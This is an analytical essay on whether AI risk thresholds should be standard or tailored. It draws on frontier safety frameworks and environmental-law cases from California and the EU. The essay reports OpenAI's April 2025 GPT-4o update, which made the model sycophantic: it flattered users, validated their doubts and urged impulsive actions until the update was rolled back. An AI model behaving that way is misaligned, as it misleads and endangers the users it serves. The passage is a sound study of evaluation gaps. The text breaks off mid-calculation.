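# Standardised and tailored risk thresholds for novel AI systems

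## What a risk threshold is, and what makes one standard or tailored

Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) usually judge whether a new system is safe enough by comparing it with thresholds. A threshold is a level set before a decision, and crossing it triggers a defined response, such as a fuller review, extra safeguards, or a refusal to release. A standard threshold applies unchanged to every system in a class. A tailored, or case-specific, threshold is based on the hazards and setting of a single system. Agencies that review the environmental effects of roads, dams and power plants have argued since the 1970s over which kind to use.

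The choice between standard and tailored thresholds matters most when a system passes every item on an evaluator's list and its main hazard is not on the list. Something close to this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model. The update's scores on offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live trial seemed to like it. But it also made the model markedly sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had no launch evaluation for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no threshold for that kind of evidence and relied on the good evaluation and trial results. It completed the rollout on 25 April and began a full rollback three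 days later.

### Hazards, risks and checklists

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a pollutant or a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes both terms from international safety standards. Under those standards, an organisation first sets its criteria, then identifies hazards, estimates the risk from each, and finally judges the significance of that risk against the criteria. Here, an effect is significant if it is judged serious enough to require fuller review, safeguards or refusal.

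A checklist is a fixed list of effects or capabilities that an evaluator must consider. Most published criteria combine a checklist, which determines which hazards are measured, with thresholds for how much of each is unacceptable. The two fail in different ways. The GPT-4o update exposed a gap in a checklist. Nobody had measured sycophancy, so no threshold for it, however strict, would have stopped the launch.

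### Selecting cases and accepting risks

Some risk thresholds are used to select cases for closer review, and others to determine whether a risk is acceptable. If a selection threshold catches a harmless system, the result is one unnecessary review, but if an acceptance threshold is too lax, a dangerous system is released with an official finding that it is safe enough.

Evaluators can choose from three quantities when setting a threshold for an AI system. A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). A capability threshold describes what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for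 Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry association, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens.

A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) had to take their examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those two limits, operators must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

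Of the three quantities, those closer to harm are harder to measure. A developer can count training compute, and even forecast it before the model exists, but a small, efficient model may have dangerous abilities while a larger one has none, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. Risk is what the public cares about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. Koessler and colleagues therefore use compute thresholds only to select models for further scrutiny, and capability thresholds to trigger safeguards in practice. They consider risk thresholds the ideal basis for decisions, but an immature one. Practice in 2026 was similar, with developers most often expressing their acceptance criteria as capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues, who reported this finding, objected that a capability is only a proxy for risk, because it leaves out factors such as how many people want to misuse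 it and how well defended their targets are.

The US National Environmental Policy Act requires a federal agency to prepare a full environmental impact statement before any major action "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". Colburn's *The Risk in Discretion* (2016) described the three routes then open to an agency. It could exempt a routine category of action, write a shorter assessment that usually ended in a finding of no significant impact, or prepare the full statement. Exemptions outnumbered short assessments by more than ten to one, and short assessments outnumbered full statements by about ten to one, so perhaps one action in a hundred received a full statement. Even then the agency could go ahead, because the Supreme Court held in 1989 that an agency that has properly identified and evaluated the environmental costs may decide that other values outweigh them.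 Colburn reads "significance" as a risk threshold made up of magnitude, probability and uncertainty, though he concedes that few courts have expressly treated it that way. One factor in the federal rules of the time was whether effects were highly uncertain or involved "unique or unknown risks", so an agency could select a project for review partly because its hazards were unfamiliar, whereas a compute threshold takes no account of unfamiliarity.

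A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks from its most capable models. Its thresholds are used both to trigger further assessment and to decide whether to proceed. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to running light evaluations at trigger points, which they may define by time, training compute or user access, among other things. Before release, they carry out a full assessment in which they identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and compare the result with acceptance criteria. If a risk is not acceptable, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment. They then decide whether to proceed based on the result, whereas an environmental impact statement informs a decision but does not dictate it. Not every framework includes all of these elements. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*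 (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of twelve developers' policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, nine contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development.

### Three meanings of "standard"

People who call a threshold "standard" may mean that it is the same for all developers, that one developer applies it to all of its models, or that someone set it before seeing any results. A threshold can have some of these properties without the others.

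| Threshold | Same for all developers | Same for all of one developer's models | Fixed before results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU's compute threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A capability threshold in one developer's framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| A threshold that an evaluator writes for one new model before testing it | No | No | Yes |
| A threshold that an evaluator writes for one new model after testing it | No | No | No |

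Uniformity across developers is the rarest of the three. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared developers' policies on cyberattacks. They found that Google DeepMind's threshold was based on additional expected harm and OpenAI's on what the model can do, while Anthropic's policy had no threshold. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. The researchers propose a common minimum that any developer may exceed, and a shared way of measuring it.

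Fixing a threshold in advance is a weaker demand than standardising it. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that the EU Code lets each developer choose the level of risk it will accept, provided that it does so beforehand and so cannot adjust its tolerance just before a release. This matters because companies, as Koessler and colleagues put it, have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that whatever risk they have found is acceptable. A tailored threshold can address this problem too. An evaluator who writes down which result would stop a model's release before testing it is bound as firmly as she would be by a general rule. The objection that tailoring invites excuses applies when the evaluator sets the threshold after testing.

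A threshold whose wording stays fixed can still allow the level of risk to change. Many developers measure marginal risk, which is the risk that a system adds to a chosen baseline, such as existing tools or rival models. If the baseline is whatever competitors have already released, it shifts with each new release. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed, even though each developer has kept to its own limit.

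### One accepted level, different indicators

The amount of risk that a society or a company will accept is different from the sign that a system has reached that amount. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that developers first set a risk tolerance and then translate it into measurable indicators and targets for safeguards. In grading one developer's policy, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) asks for a maximum accepted risk that is separate from the indicators and adds that this maximum need not differ between domains. The accepted level of risk can therefore be standard while the indicator is tailored.

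A small calculation makes this concrete. Anterola and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the harm to expect from a model under release condition *r* is the harm to expect under ordinary public access, multiplied by an exposure factor:

E[H_r] = s_r × E[H_public]

The exposure factor is 1 when the public uses the model through the developer's own interface and less than 1 when access is restricted. It can exceed 1 when the developer publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters), since users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the accepted limit is $100 million of added expected harm a year, and that the factor is 0.5 for vetted customers and 4 for open weights. A model for public access reaches the limit when its test scores imply $100 million of harm under public access. An open-weight model reaches it at scores that imply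 $25 million, and a model for vetted customers at scores that imply $200 million. The limit is the same in all three cases, but the test score that should stop a release differs. In practice, the exposure factors are the least reliable part of the calculation, and the paper's own values are only illustrations.

Thresholds don't have to set the same accepted level of risk everywhere, so a common level is a policy choice. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes experts' warnings against applying one standard to every domain, because cybercrime is an established problem and the risks from autonomous AI are more novel. That warning seems to apply more to the risk estimates than to the limit. A death counts the same whatever caused it, but an estimate near the limit is more trustworthy if it rests on years of incident data than if it rests on conjecture. The limit itself can vary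 for other reasons. For example, Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk thresholds for vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

### Three kinds of novelty

Frontier systems are novel by definition, as participants in the OECD discussions observed, but some kinds of novelty make fixed criteria much harder to apply than others do.

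The mildest form of novelty is an increase in a capability already on the evaluator's list. For example, a new model might find software flaws, a listed capability, faster than its predecessor did. Fixed thresholds are meant for this case. The tests may be too easy to measure the new model's ability, but the criterion still applies.

A new route to a listed harm is harder. Take a break-in to a company's computer network, which an attacker can begin either by deceiving an employee (phishing) or by exploiting a flaw in software. Anterola and colleagues give the chance that at least one of the two works:

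p_access = 1 − (1 − p_phish)(1 − p_vuln)

If an attacker can gain access by phishing or by exploiting a software flaw, and each has an independent 0.1 chance of success, the probability of access is 0.19. If a new AI model raises the chance of successful phishing to 0.6 and leaves the other unchanged, the probability of access rises to 0.64. A capability threshold for exploiting software flaws would not capture this increase, because that ability has not changed. A threshold on harm would capture it only if the risk model included phishing. Koessler and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to map all such pathways for a general-purpose technology.

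Unlisted harms are the biggest problem for fixed criteria, because the evaluator has no test for them and so no result to compare with a threshold. A very broad risk threshold, such as a cap on expected deaths from any cause, would cover an unlisted harm in principle, but someone must still think of the harm before anyone can estimate it.

Most current safety benchmarks test for risks that people already expect. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 210 benchmarks by the kind of risk each one tests. They placed 170 under predefined, known risks and 33 under risks that researchers anticipate but do not yet understand well. Only two looked for wholly unforeseen behaviour. These counts show where researchers put their effort, but not how often unforeseen harms occur. A longer list of risks would not close the gap. Even the *International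 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of the field, cautions that its categories of risk are not exhaustive. CSET explains that under the EU Code, developers must always assess four specified risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation) and must also look for others that their own model might pose.

A harm can be known and still be unlisted. Yu and colleagues group together five benchmarks for problems that specialists have documented but safety testing rarely covers. Sycophancy was much like this in 2025. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged it, staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company was researching the related problem of emotional reliance. But the tests that governed the launch did not include sycophancy, and OpenAI began adding evaluations for it after the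 rollback.

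## Published thresholds in environmental law and the duty to look beyond them

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires public agencies to consider credible evidence that a project will do serious damage, even if the project meets every published environmental threshold. The act covers projects that agencies carry out and private projects that they approve. Courts and officials have argued for decades over what this duty requires. Much of the argument concerns effects that the published criteria do not cover, just as OpenAI's launch tests did not cover sycophancy.

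### From checklist to full report

Under CEQA, the agency with the main responsibility for a project (the lead agency) must decide whether the project may have a significant effect on the environment. The act defines such an effect as a substantial, or potentially substantial, adverse change in the physical conditions of the area. If the project may have such an effect, the agency must prepare an environmental impact report.

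Most agencies start from the sample checklist in Appendix G of the CEQA Guidelines, the state regulations that implement the act. In 2004 the checklist's categories included hydrology and water quality, with ten questions, and biological resources, with six. An official answers each question by ticking one of four boxes, from "no impact" to "potentially significant impact". If even one answer is "potentially significant impact", a full report is compulsory.

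Appendix G also states that agencies must consider substantial evidence of impacts that are not on the form, and that its questions are not necessarily thresholds of significance. Some questions contain a threshold, such as whether a project would violate any water quality standard. Others ask only whether an effect would be substantial, so an official who uses them as criteria still has no level to compare the effect with.

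The list also changes slowly. The California Natural Resources Agency wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons for Regulatory Action* (2018) that the Guidelines were last comprehensively updated in the late 1990s. The 2018 revision added questions on wildfire that a 2012 law had called for. If officials take six years to add questions the legislature has asked for, agencies have to rely on the duty to consider unlisted effects in the meantime.

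The initial study can lead to three outcomes. If there is no substantial evidence of a significant effect, the agency issues a short document called a negative declaration. If the applicant agrees to changes that would clearly prevent any significant effect, the agency issues a mitigated negative declaration. Otherwise it writes the full report, which identifies the significant effects, ways to reduce them and alternatives to the project. The agency can then approve the project only if it finds that it has avoided or reduced those effects, or that the available measures are infeasible and the benefits outweigh the remaining harm, a requirement that federal review does not impose.

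### Thresholds that hold "normally"

Agencies can avoid judging every effect from scratch by publishing thresholds. Section 15064.7 of the Guidelines (*Thresholds of Significance*, California Code of Regulations) defines a threshold as an identifiable level of a particular environmental effect, which may be quantitative, qualitative or based on performance. The agency will "normally" find the effect significant if a project exceeds that level, and less than significant if the project stays within it. The word "normally" makes the threshold a presumption about typical projects, so an agency can judge an unusual project differently.

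An agency that wants a threshold for general use must develop it through public review, adopt it by ordinance, resolution, rule or regulation, and support it with substantial evidence. It may borrow a threshold from another agency or from experts, but it needs evidence for that choice too. Since the 2018 amendments, the section has also expressly allowed agencies to use thresholds case by case, without formally adopting them. California therefore makes it easier to create a tailored threshold than a general one, presumably because a bad general threshold will lead agencies to misjudge many projects instead of one.

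The section also sets conditions for an agency that uses an existing environmental standard, such as a pollution limit, as its threshold. The standard must address the effect that the project causes. For example, meeting a limit on pollutants in a stream does not show that removing water from the stream is harmless. The agency must also explain why the standard is relevant to the project and how meeting it keeps the project's impacts, including its contribution to cumulative harm, below the level of significance.

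San Diego County failed to meet the evidence requirement. In 2022 it adopted thresholds that exempted some developments from any analysis of the driving they would cause, which California measures in vehicle miles travelled. One threshold exempted projects in villages and other "infill" areas, which are already largely built up, and another exempted those that would generate fewer than 110 car trips a day. In *Cleveland National Forest Foundation v. County of San Diego* (2025), the California Court of Appeal ruled against both thresholds.

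The county had reasoned that people in denser places drive less. The court accepted this as a generalisation but held that it did not show that the effect was insignificant, because an effect can be smaller than the alternative and still be significant. On one measure, the county average was 21.85 vehicle miles per person, and a project's effect counted as insignificant only if its figure was at least 15 per cent lower, at 18.57 or less. The infill areas were generally above the average. A separate, unchallenged threshold already exempted areas that met the target, so the infill threshold could make a difference only in areas that did not.

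The 110-trip figure had stronger backing, since it came from the state's own advisers. But they had derived it from projects across California, and the county offered no evidence that it suited local conditions. The judges described the burden of producing such evidence as "not an onerous one". The same court had earlier rejected the county's greenhouse gas threshold for a similar reason. As the ruling shows, an expert body's recommendation supports using a standard threshold only to the extent that the cases behind it resemble the cases it will be used to judge.

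Under section 15064(b)(2) of *Determining the Significance of the Environmental Effects Caused by a Project*, in the California Code of Regulations, an agency that relies on a threshold should briefly explain how compliance means that the project's impacts are less than significant. Even if the threshold is well supported, the agency must also consider substantial evidence that those impacts may be significant despite compliance. The California Natural Resources Agency, which added this text in 2018, wrote that agencies must not apply thresholds "in a rote manner". It also maintained that the amendment added no substantive requirements beyond those the courts had already imposed.

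### The fair argument test

The courts' reasoning rests on a test that the California Supreme Court set out in 1974. An agency must prepare a full report whenever substantial evidence supports a fair argument that a project may have a significant effect, even if other substantial evidence shows that it will not. The agency may not weigh the evidence and go with the stronger side. If a qualified hydrologist's data show that a project could dry up a stream, the agency has to write the report even if its own hydrologist's data show that the project would not.

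Speculation does not meet even this low standard. Under section 15064, substantial evidence means facts, reasonable assumptions based on facts, and expert opinion supported by facts. Unsubstantiated opinion and clearly inaccurate evidence do not count, and public controversy is not enough by itself. In marginal cases, if experts disagree about whether an effect is significant and facts support their opinions, the agency must treat the effect as significant.

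The test is suitable for selecting projects for closer review, but it protects people much better against known but unlisted hazards than against hazards so new that nobody has collected any facts about them. The unease of GPT-4o's expert testers alone would probably not meet California's definition of substantial evidence, but a set of conversations in which the model praised reckless plans probably would.

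### The 2002 ruling on automatic standards

In 1998 the state's Resources Agency tried to give environmental standards more authority than the fair argument test allowed. Its new guideline, section 15064(h), required agencies to find an effect insignificant if the effect complied with a standard that met five conditions. Among other things, the standard had to govern the same effect, and a public agency had to have adopted it through public review to protect the environment. Three environmental groups sued, and a trade association of homebuilders joined the case to defend the guideline. The trial court struck the guideline down, and the builders appealed without the state.

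In *Communities for a Better Environment v. California Resources Agency* (2002), the court ruled against the state's guideline on thresholds. Acting Presiding Justice Davis agreed that thresholds promote consistency, efficiency and predictability, but he objected to making compliance with them conclusive. An agency that followed the guideline would have to declare an effect insignificant even if it had substantial evidence of serious harm, and the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) required a full report in those circumstances.

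The builders argued that the fair argument test applied only to the decision whether to write a report, not to the choice of a threshold. This was reasonable, since an agency needs some freedom in setting thresholds. Davis replied that the dispute was about applying an established standard in a way that shut out all other evidence, not about how an agency establishes a standard.

The guideline did let an agency set a standard aside if it concluded, on all the evidence, that the standard was inappropriate for the project. The court found this exception inadequate because only the agency could decide whether to use it, and opponents with good evidence could not compel the agency to look further. An override, meaning a rule that lets evidence about a particular case displace the result of a standard threshold, was therefore not enough if only the body relying on the threshold could invoke it.

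The same judgment upheld a guideline on cumulative harm, under which an agency "may" treat a project's contribution as minor if it complies with an approved plan, such as one for air quality. The wording permitted that finding but did not require it, so the court could read the guideline as leaving the fair argument test in place. The court also agreed with the trial court's decision to uphold section 15064.7, which uses the word "normally". Of California's rules on thresholds, it struck down only the one that made them automatic.

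### The Amador Canal

The 2002 ruling dealt with standards that might be set at the wrong level for a particular project. The guideline the court struck down still required the ordinary test for any effect that no standard governed. Two years later, the same court heard a dispute over an effect that, according to the project's opponents, the agency's criteria did not mention.

The Amador Canal was a mostly unlined earthen ditch, built in 1870, that carried water about 23 miles from Lake Tabeaud to the Tanner Reservoir. The Amador Water Agency wanted to replace it with a pipeline about eight miles long, which would lose less water, keep it cleaner and make the supply more reliable. But field studies in 1998 found that leaks from the canal added to the flow in parts of six streams, especially between June and October, and probably kept some of those streams running all year.

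The agency reported all this openly. In its draft report of September 2000, it predicted that the south fork of Jackson Creek would become intermittent in August, September and possibly October in all but the wettest years, and that several other streams would also dry up seasonally. It then concluded that the change was not "a significant hydrological impact per se", because any effects on water quality or wildlife were discussed elsewhere.

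The agency had reached that conclusion using standards of significance copied largely word for word from the Appendix G checklist. It used seven of the checklist's ten questions on hydrology and water quality as its criteria for water resources. A local group, Protect the Historic Amador Waterways, sued in June 2001. It argued that the criteria were too narrow and irrelevant to this project because none of them dealt with the seasonal loss of flow in a stream, and that the agency had found this loss insignificant only because it relied on the checklist.

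In *Protect the Historic Amador Waterways v. Amador Water Agency* (2004), Justice Robie ruled for the group, on narrower grounds than it had asked for. The agency had described the loss of flow as a return to the conditions before 1870, but he found that it was clearly an effect on the environment, because the streams' existing flow was part of the area's physical conditions. The agency could decide whether the effect was significant, but its failure to give reasons for its "bare conclusion" was itself a breach of the act. Without reasons, the court could not tell whether the agency had relied on evidence or had mechanically applied criteria that did not cover the effect.

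The judgment also extended the 2002 ruling, which had concerned the decision whether to prepare a full report. Robie held that thresholds could not automatically decide significance within a full report either, and that the agency must "consider and resolve every fair argument" about possible significant effects, whether or not the project met a threshold. According to *Court Rejects Water Project EIR Because Of Its 'Bare Conclusion'* (2004), from the planning publication CP&DR, Robie was the trial judge who had originally struck down the automatic guideline.

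The court required the water agency only to set aside its approval of the report and correct the section on water resources. The agency did not have to start again, and it could still find the loss of flow insignificant if it explained why. The group lost its other complaint, about riverside vegetation. The report's only sentence on that subject asserted that the plants would "continue to thrive" without the leaks, and the court accepted this as a reason. The group could have argued that no substantial evidence supported the sentence, but it had not done so.

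The agency in Amador County had identified the hazard. It had commissioned a detailed study, measured the loss of stream flow and published the result, but the criteria it used to judge that result did not fit the loss. OpenAI, by contrast, had no measurements of sycophancy to judge. A wider search for hazards would have helped OpenAI but would not have protected the streams, because the agency needed a criterion that fitted the loss of flow, or a reasoned judgement without one.

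### Review once a full report exists

Evidence against an agency's threshold carries less weight in a full report than at the screening stage. At screening, a hydrologist who predicts that a stream will run dry can force a closer look just by supporting the prediction with facts. In the full report, the agency weighs that prediction against the other evidence and may reject it. The California Natural Resources Agency stated that the 2018 amendments did not change this.

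Judges also become more deferential. They presume that the agency was right to certify the report, and its opponents have to prove otherwise. If the dispute is over facts, the court asks whether substantial evidence supports the agency's conclusion, and does not substitute its own judgement. But the court does not defer if the agency has left out something the law requires. The water agency lost because of such an omission, and might well have won if it had written a few sensible paragraphs about the streams.

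An opponent of a threshold who presents credible evidence can therefore obtain a full investigation, whatever the other evidence shows, but after the investigation is entitled only to a reasoned answer. This division seems sensible for a system that separates deciding which cases to investigate from deciding which risks to accept. It also makes the duty to look beyond a threshold mainly procedural. California requires its agencies to consider the evidence and explain their decisions, but leaves most of the judgement to them.

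### Size thresholds in European law

The European Union's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive gives published thresholds more authority than California does. Under the original 1985 directive, projects listed in Annex I always needed an assessment. Projects in Annex II, which included peat extraction, new forests and flood-relief works, needed one only if a member state considered that their characteristics required it. Amendments in 1997 specified that states could decide by examining projects case by case, by setting thresholds or criteria, or by doing both. Whichever method they chose, states had to take account of common selection criteria covering a project's characteristics, location and potential impact.

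Under the preamble to the 1997 amendments, reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, member states need not individually examine projects below their thresholds, whereas a Californian agency has no equivalent permission to ignore evidence about a project that complies with a threshold. However, the directive has always required an assessment of projects likely to have significant effects because of their "nature, size or location", and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has used that phrase to limit what a threshold may exclude.

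The leading case arose in the Netherlands, which required an assessment for a new dyke only if it was at least five kilometres long and had a cross-section of at least 250 square metres. When the municipality of Sliedrecht approved dyke works below that size, Kraaijeveld, a waterway construction firm, went to court because the plan would cut it off from navigable water and ruin its business. Kraaijeveld and the European Commission argued that no river dyke project in the country met the criteria. The Dutch government replied that the exempt projects did no harm.

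In *Aannemersbedrijf P.K. Kraaijeveld BV e.a. v Gedeputeerde Staten van Zuid-Holland* (1996), the Commission argued that a state must still examine each project, even with thresholds in place. The CJEU rejected this, because no state would bother to set thresholds if it had to examine every project anyway. But the court also held that a state could not set thresholds so high that, in practice, they exempted every project of a given type in advance, unless all the excluded projects, taken together, were unlikely to have significant effects. A court therefore has to test the threshold against the whole range of projects that might come forward in that country, not against the single project in dispute.

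Ireland's thresholds also failed because they depended on area alone. They were 50 hectares for peat extraction, 70 for new forests and 100 for land reclamation. In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the CJEU held that a state may not set thresholds by size without also considering the nature and location of projects. Even a small project can do serious damage in a place sensitive to the slightest change. The judges' main example was planting forests on active blanket bog, which destroys the bog's ecosystem however small the plantation.

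Size thresholds also allowed harm to accumulate. Different developers could plant neighbouring areas, each staying under 70 hectares over three years, and none would need an assessment. In the Burren, a limestone landscape rich in plants and archaeological remains, a survey found 59 new reclamation sites covering 256 hectares, an average of just over four hectares each, against a threshold of 100. At Clonfinane Bog, peat extraction began in 1994 on an area below the limit, and by the time anyone asked about an assessment in 1996, it had spread beyond 50 hectares. Ireland did not dispute that no peat project had ever been assessed.

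Ireland objected that the Commission had not proved that anyone was abusing the thresholds. The CJEU replied that the rules were defective as worded, and that a law meant to prevent harm would make little sense if its enforcers had to wait for harm to happen. If challenging a threshold required evidence of past damage, a poor threshold for a novel hazard would stay in place for as long as the hazard was new. The Commission still had to prove its case on other points, and it lost on sheep farming because it had not shown that grazing as practised in Ireland was a "project" under the directive.

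The judges suggested that a state could remedy this by setting several thresholds of different sizes and applying each according to the nature or location of the project. These thresholds are still fixed in advance, and an official can apply them without a full investigation, but they match the hazard more closely than a single figure does. The EU's own compute threshold for AI models is a single size limit of the kind Ireland used.

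States have been slow to look beyond published thresholds. When a company applied to build in central Vienna, within a UNESCO World Heritage Site, Austria was still using size thresholds for urban development of 15 hectares of land and 150,000 square metres of floor space, IEU Monitoring reported. The CJEU announced in a 2023 press release, *The requirement to carry out an environmental impact assessment for an urban development project*, that the need for an assessment could not depend exclusively on a project's size.

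Even a better threshold has to be enforced. In 2003 the European Commission asked the Court of Justice to fine Ireland €21,600 a day for failing to carry out the 1999 judgment on peat. A minister told the Irish parliament, in a debate published by the Oireachtas (2005), that new regulations would generally exempt only extraction below ten hectares. Ireland corrected its threshold, but the Commission took it back to court in June 2026. *Commission decides to refer Ireland to the Court of Justice of the European Union* reports that operators were still cutting significant amounts of peat without permission or assessment, especially on sites below 50 hectares, and that local authorities were not acting.

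### Thresholds as evidence, and what the duty costs

Californian and European law both let officials use a threshold to judge whether a project's harm is significant, until someone shows that the threshold is a poor guide to that harm. In California, anyone with substantial evidence about a single project can require the agency to look beyond a threshold that the project meets, whereas in Europe a challenger has to show that the threshold itself is defective, for instance because it ignores location. The Californian approach is better suited to a single unusual case, which is what a novel AI system usually is. The European approach gives developers more certainty, and when a threshold fails, it is corrected for everyone.

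The obvious objection to this duty is that it takes time and invites litigation. A developer who has met every published threshold wants the matter closed, and the builders in the 2002 case were defending a rule that would have closed it. The Amador appeal succeeded almost three years after the agency approved its pipeline, because an explanation was missing. Challengers also need not care about the environment. Kraaijeveld used the law on dyke assessments to fight for its access to the river. Ireland argued that assessing small plots of bog would cost so much compared with the likely return that nobody would cut peat there at all.

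Some of this burden is avoidable. The explanation California requires can be brief, and in Amador County one sentence on vegetation was enough. Speculation does not count as substantial evidence, and once a full report exists, an agency can reject opposing experts if it has good evidence of its own. For small projects, Ireland could have kept a generous threshold for ordinary land and set a strict one for sensitive bogs.

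But the objection still has force at the screening stage, where one qualified expert can force an agency to write a full report it thinks unnecessary. An agency cannot know in advance which omissions a court will fault, so it has a reason to document everything. The full burden is also unknown, because court judgments don't cover the reports agencies wrote to avoid being sued or the projects developers abandoned. Some critics want to do more than trim the process. They would make California's checklist exclusive, so that an effect missing from it could not trigger review. If the Amador group was right about the agency's criteria, that rule would have spared the agency three years in court, but the agency would not have had to explain why it did not matter that the streams would run dry.

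## How environmental review judged hazards its criteria did not cover

Environmental reviewers faced both greenhouse gases and genetically engineered bacteria before anyone had written criteria for judging them. California's agencies and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, could each borrow a threshold made for another purpose, invent one, or wait for somebody else to set a standard.

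### Greenhouse gases without a threshold

In 2006 California's legislature passed AB 32, which required the state to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2020. The law gave officials no method for judging a single housing estate or factory, and the sample checklist in Appendix G of the Guidelines had no question on greenhouse gases. In 2007 the legislature passed SB 97, which ordered the state to write guidance. In March 2010 a new section of the Guidelines, 15064.4, took effect along with two new checklist questions: whether a project's emissions may have a significant impact on the environment, and whether the project conflicts with a plan, policy or regulation for reducing greenhouse gas emissions.

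Climate change was a poor fit for CEQA, which reviews individual projects, because no single development changes the climate measurably. The law covers such cases by counting a contribution as "cumulatively considerable" if it is small by itself but matters when added to the effects of past, current and probable future projects. That definition doesn't give officials a threshold to apply. If they treated any emissions as considerable, almost every new building would need a full environmental impact report. But if they treated only very large emissions that way, thousands of small projects could pass review and together cause the state to miss its target.

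Section 15064.4 did not set a level at which emissions become significant. Under the text that the California Natural Resources Agency (2009) adopted, an agency should make a good-faith effort to describe, calculate or estimate a project's emissions. It may use a numerical model, a qualitative analysis or performance standards, but it must support its choice of model with substantial evidence and should explain the model's limitations. It should then consider the change from existing conditions, any threshold it decides is applicable, and the project's compliance with an official plan for reducing emissions. As with California's other thresholds, compliance does not settle whether the emissions are significant.

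Officials therefore had to set their own thresholds, both before 2010 and after. State officials and regional air districts proposed various numerical limits. The Supreme Court of California found in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Cal. Dept. Fish & Wildlife* (2015) that none of these had been widely accepted, and that there was more agreement on asking whether a project was consistent with the goals of AB 32.

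The San Francisco Bay Area's air district went furthest towards a fixed number. In June 2010 it approved a threshold for new land-use projects of 1,100 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year (the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect as the greenhouse gases emitted). By 2012 the district had stopped recommending its thresholds because a homebuilders' association had sued over the way it issued them. The part of the dispute that reached the state's Supreme Court did not concern the greenhouse gas threshold. For several years the district did not recommend that threshold, although no court had found it invalid.

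### Newhall Ranch and the 29 per cent target

Newhall Ranch was a plan for up to 20,885 homes and nearly 58,000 residents on almost 12,000 acres north-west of Los Angeles. The California Department of Fish and Wildlife, the lead agency, estimated that the finished development would emit 269,053 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. The site's existing oil wells and farms emitted about 10,000 tonnes a year, which the department treated as zero to avoid understating the increase. The department then judged the increase by whether it would impede the state's compliance with AB 32, rather than by its size. It argued that nobody had established at what quantity emissions become significant, and that no agency had adopted a threshold that applied.

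For a measure of that, the department turned to a statewide plan that the California Air Resources Board had published in 2008. The board had forecast the state's emissions in 2020 under "business as usual", meaning with no new measures to reduce them, and arrived at 596 million tonnes. The 1990 level was 427 million. The state therefore had to cut its emissions by about 29 per cent from business as usual. The department made a similar forecast for Newhall Ranch, which came to 390,046 tonnes, and compared it with the emissions it expected:

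1 − 269,053 / 390,046 = 0.31

Because 31 per cent was more than 29 per cent, the department concluded that the project's emissions were not significant. It approved the project in December 2010. The Center for Biological Diversity and four other groups sued.

Environmental review normally compares a project with the land as it is, and the groups objected that the department had compared this one with a hypothetical development. They had a good precedent in a 2010 case, in which the same court ruled against an air district that had measured a refinery's new pollution against the maximum its old permits allowed, a level the refinery did not reach in normal operation. But the court treated this case differently because the department had openly reported the full increase over existing conditions and used the hypothetical development only to measure how efficient the design was.

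The majority also had positive reasons for accepting the efficiency measure. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, and the future residents of Newhall Ranch would produce emissions somewhere even if nobody built it. The state's own plan assumed that the population would grow, and aimed to reduce emissions from about 14 tonnes per person to about 10. A project that made its share of that reduction could reasonably be counted as helping to meet the state's goal. A weakness of efficiency measures is that a project of any size can pass them, but the judges thought one made at least as much sense here as an absolute limit.

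The department lost because nothing in the record showed that a single new development needed to achieve the same percentage reduction that the board had calculated for the whole state. The state attorney general's office had already raised this problem in a letter about an air district's plan, reasoning that new development would probably have to do better than the average because old buildings and vehicles would go on emitting and are harder to improve. One of the groups had sent the department this letter, and the department replied that the board's plan also called for cuts from existing buildings and that, by one air district's analysis, the sectors driven by land use needed to cut only 26.2 per cent.

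Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how much depends on the missing evidence. Let *s* be the share of business-as-usual emissions that comes from new development, and let *c* stand for the percentage cut in each group. The state reaches its target when

s × c_new + (1 − s) × c_old = 0.29

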